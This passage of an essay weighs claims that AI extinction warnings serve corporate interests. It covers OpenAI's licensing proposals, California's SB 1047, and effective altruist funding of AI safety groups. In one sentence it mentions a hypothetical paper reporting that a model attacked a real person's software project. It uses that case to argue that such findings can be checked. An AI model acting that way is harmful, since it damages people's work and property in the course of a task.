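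The analogy is weaker for Masnick's solution. If I am careless with data I control, I mostly hurt myself. But if I have a model that can help someone make a pathogen, my neighbours bear much of the risk, and giving each of them a copy does not protect them. His solution works for AI only if present models are not that dangerous, or if defenders gain at least as much from open models as attackers do.

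### Alarm as advertising

Masnick mentioned in passing that much of the doom talk resembled a sales technique in which a company frightens people and then offers the solution. Weiss-Blatt developed that idea the same week in her Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. Her first example is Sam Altman, who had described the bad outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". She argues that an executive would talk about his own product like that because it makes the product sound enormously powerful. She cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had noticed that alarm about disinformation on Facebook also helped Facebook sell ads, since advertisers want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Similarly, she argues, investors and prospective employees want to be part of a company that might build a superintelligence.

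She is harder on people who have no such product. She claims that the panic itself is the product for Eliezer Yudkowsky and for Tristan Harris, a social media critic who turned to AI. Her article ends with a checklist for spotting an "AI doomer", which includes having no evidence and believing that only oneself and a chosen few can save the world. The checklist doesn't help readers judge whether a warning is sound, because they have to decide that the scenario is made up before they can apply it.

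Altman's history also fits her explanation badly. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post, written before OpenAI existed, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Weiss-Blatt herself quotes his 2016 remarks about his stock of guns, gold and gas masks, made when OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory without a commercial product. He may have found later that the fear was good for business, but he does not seem to have invented it for that purpose.

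Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 former OpenAI employees complained to the US financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning the authorities about safety risks. A company that profits from fear of AI should welcome such warnings. Weiss-Blatt could answer that vague talk of awesome power sells products but specific complaints about sloppy testing don't, so a company may encourage the talk and suppress the complaints. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to pay attention to the specific complaints.

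### What the companies asked for

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that he wanted a new agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of those that broke safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said something similar, according to Brookings. Masnick responded in Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, which has no visible byline but refers to the April post as its writer's own. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google, had just argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, because open-source developers were overtaking both. Masnick concluded that Altman probably wanted Congress to supply the moat that the market had not, though he agreed that there should be some rules.

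If a licence costs $5 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends half. Established companies can therefore gain from a rule that costs them money if it costs their rivals a larger share of revenue.

Altman and two OpenAI colleagues did propose an exemption that month, writing that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, took the passage as proof that OpenAI wanted to escape regulation, and also accused it of trying to keep its hold on the market. The exemption would have spared hobbyists and most start-ups, but not the competitor OpenAI had most reason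 to fear, a newcomer trying to match its best model.

By 2025 Altman had changed course. That March, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect it from state AI bills (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*). When Altman returned to the Senate in May, he no longer asked for a licensing agency. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz described him as opposing all meaningful regulation and acting as if AI had no major downside. Mowshowitz worries about extinction and was plainly disappointed, but the contrast with 2023 is still clear. Masnick was right to distrust Altman's enthusiasm for rules, but by then Altman wanted less regulation and cited competition with China to argue for it.

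SB 1047 is the best test of the moat theory, because the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it and it was meant to prevent catastrophes. The final bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Its computing threshold was a thousand times the one Weiss-Blatt objected to in the Center's earlier proposal. Developers of covered models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

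Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, argued that the $100 million condition left small start-ups free to innovate. Critics had a stronger case against an early draft, which also covered any model that matched the performance of the giant ones. *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* pointed out that start-ups might well reach that level as training became cheaper. The final version dropped that test but still made developers partly responsible for what others might do with a model after its release. That burden is heavier for a company like Meta, which publishes its models, than for one like OpenAI, which keeps them on its own servers.

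If large companies were using fear of extinction to obtain protective rules, they should have backed this bill, but in mid-August 2024 none of the major AI companies supported it, according to The Nation (2024). Local News Matters reports that Meta said the bill would deter innovation and Google said it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against it. OpenAI opposed it later that August, saying that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them, then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without quite endorsing the bill. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, said California should probably pass it.

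A defender of Masnick could say that companies like rules they write themselves and dislike the rest, which describes OpenAI's record very well. But the record doesn't support his broader statement that the doom talk only serves to bring in rules that give AI to "a few elite and powerful folks". People who feared a catastrophe wrote a bill whose costs fell on the richest developers, and most of those developers fought it. The main duties in SB 53 also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to endorse it before it became law.

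### Who benefits, who asks, and whether the danger is real

The investor Marc Andreessen made the same accusation as Masnick in the summer of 2023, and compared the AI companies to bootleggers. The comparison comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the legal shops would be shut. Fortune (2023) reports that Andreessen was especially angry about proposals to ban open-source AI. He invests in start-ups, so he has an interest in the matter too.

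Yandle's story explains how a law can attract both sincere and selfish supporters, but not whether drink does harm. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines work. Large firms can more easily afford the expensive trials, but thalidomide was still dangerous. If a rule helps incumbents, that is a reason to redraft it, for example with a threshold like the one in SB 53. To show that the rule is unnecessary, critics have to argue that the danger is small, which Masnick hardly tried to do.

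The quarrel over the September 2026 slowdown mixes up the same questions. Dario Amodei published his call for it on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it that day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to compete less, which would leave subscribers with a worse product for their money. They accept that any company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

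These are allegations, and the plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Public statements of support on the same day may not be enough. A voluntary slowdown would also be a strange way to keep out competitors because, unlike a licence requirement, a pause among four companies gives everybody else time to catch up. The companies would gain much more if the government made the slower pace compulsory for all. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner predicts that such rules would lock the current competitors in place. Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to allow them.

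The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks the danger is real. He told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies are allowed to control its safety.

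## Effective altruist money and AI safety policy

Many warnings about AI come from nonprofits that have no model to sell but depend on a few rich donors. On Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt traces this funding. Masnick published her argument about the donors, but his own complaint in April 2023 was about the rules that talk of doom might produce and the companies those rules would help.

### The bait-and-switch charge

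In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (29 April 2024), Weiss-Blatt argues that effective altruism's founders cared most about existential risk all along, and that the movement never drifted from malaria nets to AI. She says they used global poverty to win recruits and good publicity, then steered the most committed recruits towards AI. She believes they planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members.

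Her evidence is mostly what effective altruists wrote to one another on public forums. The most damaging quotation comes from a 2011 exchange, in which a high-school student had noticed that High Impact Careers, soon renamed 80,000 Hours, only talked about lives saved. An influential member who posted as "utilitymonster" replied that this was exactly right, and that the group should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer explained that his organisation, Raising for Effective Giving, put long-term causes first but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

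The Centre for Effective Altruism described its recruitment as a funnel with six levels, from "audience" down to "leadership". In 2018 it wrote that getting a few people through every level mattered more than moving everyone forward by one. Political parties and churches recruit similarly, which isn't sinister if newcomers can find out what the inner circle believes. Some newcomers felt they had been misled. Even Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 and was happy with the focus on AI, wrote that the movement's communication resembled, with some exaggeration, "a conspiracy or a church".

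Weiss-Blatt takes her framework from a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman of the University of Antwerp. Gleiberman (2023), *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, makes the same argument as the dissertation in nearly the same words. Gleiberman spent four years reading the movement's websites and forums without taking part, and drew on 4,836 documents for the paper. She argues that effective altruists use the same words for different things depending on the audience. To a newcomer, "impartiality" means that a child in sub-Saharan Africa matters as much as a child next door. Accepting this brings the newcomer partway to accepting what committed members mean by the word, which is that someone born in a million years matters as much as someone alive today.

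Gleiberman also points out that Toby Ord was already working with Nick Bostrom in 2004, several years before Ord launched the giving pledge that made him known. Nick Beckstead presented himself to the press as a campaigner against global poverty while writing a doctoral thesis on the far future. These facts are hard to reconcile with the story that a charity movement came across AI late. But because she relies on close reading and quotation, she can show that influential people said these things, not how many members agreed with them.

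Gleiberman is also gentler about motives than Weiss-Blatt. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), a companion paper, she calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. But she describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight" and says she has no doubt that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good. Weiss-Blatt writes of deliberate deception and adds that converts helped make the movement's leaders rich.

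### The quotations in context

Weiss-Blatt quotes William MacAskill, who wrote on the forum LessWrong in November 2012 that people who start thinking about effective altruism commonly end up ranking existential risk at or near the top. He was answering a reader who asked where members of 80,000 Hours gave their money, and said that 34% of those surveyed planned to give to existential risk. His post, an appeal for donations, also gave the figure for global poverty, 61%, and acknowledged that the sample was only 26 people. This openness suggests that he wasn't hiding an agenda, but LessWrong's readers already worried about AI, so it is little evidence of what he told everyone else.

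Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 remark is just as blunt in context. He regarded the rest of effective altruism as important only because it might eventually bring more people into "the actual plot". He thought that nobody looking back from a hundred million years in the future would consider malaria nets the most important thing about our time. Another commenter called this a terrible argument. Yudkowsky was giving his own opinion, and he had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), not the Centre for Effective Altruism. His remark is therefore good evidence of what one very influential ally wanted from the movement, but weaker evidence of what its founders had planned.

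The quotation from Scott Alexander loses the most context by being cut. It comes from *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post replying to the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews, who had complained that AI was taking over the movement. Alexander did write that existential risk "isn't the most useful public face for effective altruism", but in the next sentence he asked the movement to include people who care about existential risk and treat them with respect. He was defending the cause on a popular blog, and mentioned that he gave it less than a third of his own donations. Weiss-Blatt also quotes him agreeing that supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces", which fits her reading better.

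Some influential people wanted to play down AI in front of newcomers, and said so. But Weiss-Blatt gives no example of a bait-and-switch on donors, which would be worse because people would have paid for malaria nets and got AI research. Donations to the Against Malaria Foundation bought nets. Recruiters hoped to redirect newcomers' later donations and careers, and newcomers could refuse.

### What effective altruists reply

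Alexander acknowledged in the comments under Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) that existential risk had been part of effective altruism since the beginning. He thought outsiders noticed it only because every other charitable movement ignored it. Of 813 effective altruists in a recent survey, 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Global poverty came first among ten causes and AI fifth, even though websites about AI risk had done most to publicise the survey.

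A commenter called Jiro objected that "taking over" describes a trend, which one year's survey can't measure. Alexander guessed that concern about AI was shrinking as a share of the movement. Within a year, Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a priority and 80,000 Hours had put it at the top of its list, so Jiro had the better argument.

The popular books of 2015 also discussed existential risk openly. Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* ends with a chapter on it, though Gleiberman notes that Singer treated it as the far end of a philosophical conversation. Carl Shulman, a longtime member of the movement, pointed out in a comment on Alexander's post that MacAskill's own book discussed global catastrophic risks alongside poverty and animal welfare. By 2019 an official guide warned members that talking only about poverty could feel like a "bait and switch" and advised them to mention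 other causes. Some members later wanted pitches to go straight to existential risk. A post on the movement's forum, *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit, x-risk*, proposed this, and a reader complained that it left out effective altruists who had other priorities.

Holden Karnofsky's history is the best evidence against a plan made on day one, because he came to control the largest sums. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of lives saved, and later ran Open Philanthropy. In an email exchange that MIRI published, Karnofsky (2014) recalled that around 2009 he had found many of MIRI's supporters "pretty unreasonable" in how they compared MIRI with malaria charities. In Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk*, a transcript that Open Philanthropy put on its website, he told the other two that he cared about global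 catastrophes in general and distrusted drawing a sharp line between those and extinction. Two years after that conversation, he made AI safety a priority.

A sceptic can answer that Karnofsky changed his mind among people who wanted him to. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI and took part in that conversation, went to work for Open Philanthropy soon afterwards. That is a reason to wonder how many outsiders Karnofsky consulted, but his change of mind still doesn't fit a story in which the funder was in on the scheme from the start.

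### How much money, and where it went

In December 2024 Weiss-Blatt estimated the funding for the "AI existential risk" movement at $1.6 billion, spread over hundreds of organisations. About $780 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That figure includes grants for "global catastrophic risks", a label that can also cover pandemics and nuclear war.

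Another $674 million, more than two-fifths of her total, is the Future of Life Institute's wealth, nearly all of it from one gift of cryptocurrency. Her $1.6 billion total adds one group's savings to another's spending, so it is not the amount the movement has spent on warning people about AI. It is still a very large sum for a field whose whole budget Alexander put at under $5 million a year in 2015.

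Global health has received more than AI. Shulman reported that in 2015 Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to an AI research programme run by the Future of Life Institute and, in a single week that summer, $25 million to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. In 2022 it set aside $350 million for charities that GiveWell recommends. By late 2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in all. Weiss-Blatt's $780 million is about a fifth of that total, so AI is a substantial cause, but the global health giving is not a cover for it.

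Some of the AI safety money pays for persuasion. According to Weiss-Blatt, Open Philanthropy gave about $7.5 million to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to another channel, Rational Animations. She says both are tailored for children. Rational Animations told its funder that a video works better if viewers can easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole" afterwards.

Weiss-Blatt gave a smaller example in her 2026 review of the documentary *The AI Doc*. She objected that the film places Tristan Harris midway between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, although the Future of Life Institute had given his Center for Humane Technology $500,000. The institute's record of the grant, *Center for Humane Technology* (2023), is dated 19 October 2023. It confirms the amount and lists the purpose as AI policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community". Weiss-Blatt quoted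 the record accurately, and viewers of a film that treats Harris as a neutral guide would want to know about the grant.

In 2024 the Center proposed that the law treat AI systems as products, so that people injured by them could sue the developers. It also advised the lawyers for Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The funder's record doesn't itemise spending, so it doesn't show whether the grant paid for any of this work. If it helped pay for the legal advice, money from people who fear extinction supported a case about a present harm.

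Harris gave "The AI Dilemma", the alarming talk that inspired the film's producers, in March 2023, seven months before the date on the grant record, so the institute most likely chose him because he already agreed with it.

### Paid fellows in Congress

Congressional offices have small budgets and few staff who understand machine learning, so many accept fellows paid by outside organisations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, places fellows who work on AI and biosecurity in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* include support for a similar European programme, the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in AI policy.

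A fellow can influence policy more easily than a lobbyist can, because a senator will probably treat the fellow's briefing as advice from staff. Horizon says that its funders don't help choose or place fellows, but they have little need to if most applicants already share their worries. Offices should tell the public who pays such fellows, and senators should also hear from other people.

But other funders buy access this way too. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed AI fellows in Senate offices with support from companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Those senators were also deciding how to regulate the fellows' sponsors.

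### Does the money make the warnings false?

Weiss-Blatt writes that the movement is a top-down creation of a few billionaires, and treats this as a reason to dismiss its warnings about extinction. Donors' motives do affect how much weight to give testimony. Suppose a billionaire who fears AI funds ten groups because they fear it too. All ten will issue warnings whether the danger is large or small, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the billionaire's own belief. A grant for "messaging cohesion" makes their agreement even weaker evidence, because it pays people to say similar things.

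A critic can examine an argument or an experiment without trusting whoever paid for it. If a paper claims that a model attacked a real person's software project, other researchers can read the logs or repeat the test. Funding can't make a correct result wrong, but it may influence which experiments people run and which results they publicise, which is a good reason to fund sceptics too.

Money doesn't explain all the alarm about AI either. In December 2025 Weiss-Blatt reported that Stop AI, whose members blocked OpenAI's doors and expected to die, had no wealthy backer. The group had four full-time members and about fifteen volunteers in the San Francisco area, and crudely described itself as poor.

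A writer who traces funding can also end up treating everyone who receives it as one organisation. In April 2024 Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruists lobby for strict licensing, a clampdown on open-source models, and criminal liability for developers. That December she attributed these proposals, in the same words, to one group, the Center for AI Policy. A different safety group co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which did not require a licence.

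### The money on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation also have rich donors. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 to help candidates who favour light regulation and defeat those who don't. Its backers, including Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, provided more than $100 million, two hundred times the grant to Harris's organisation. In February 2026 Anthropic, also an AI company, gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

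Researchers who focus mainly on present harms also depend on donors. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reports that in October 2025 ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to reduce AI developers' influence over the technology. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists a $500,000 grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, whose attack on the pause letter Masnick quoted with approval. The grant is the same size as the one to Harris's organisation, and it is not evidence that Gebru is wrong about exploited workers or stolen data.

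Masnick has taken industry money himself. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google, sponsored *The Sky Is Rising*, his 2012 report arguing that the entertainment business was thriving in the internet age. Google was fighting the film and music industries over copyright at the time, so the conclusion suited the sponsor. The sponsorship gave readers good reason to check his figures, but it didn't show whether they were wrong. The report also has little bearing on his views on AI a decade later. When he writes about Bluesky, he discloses that he sits on its board.
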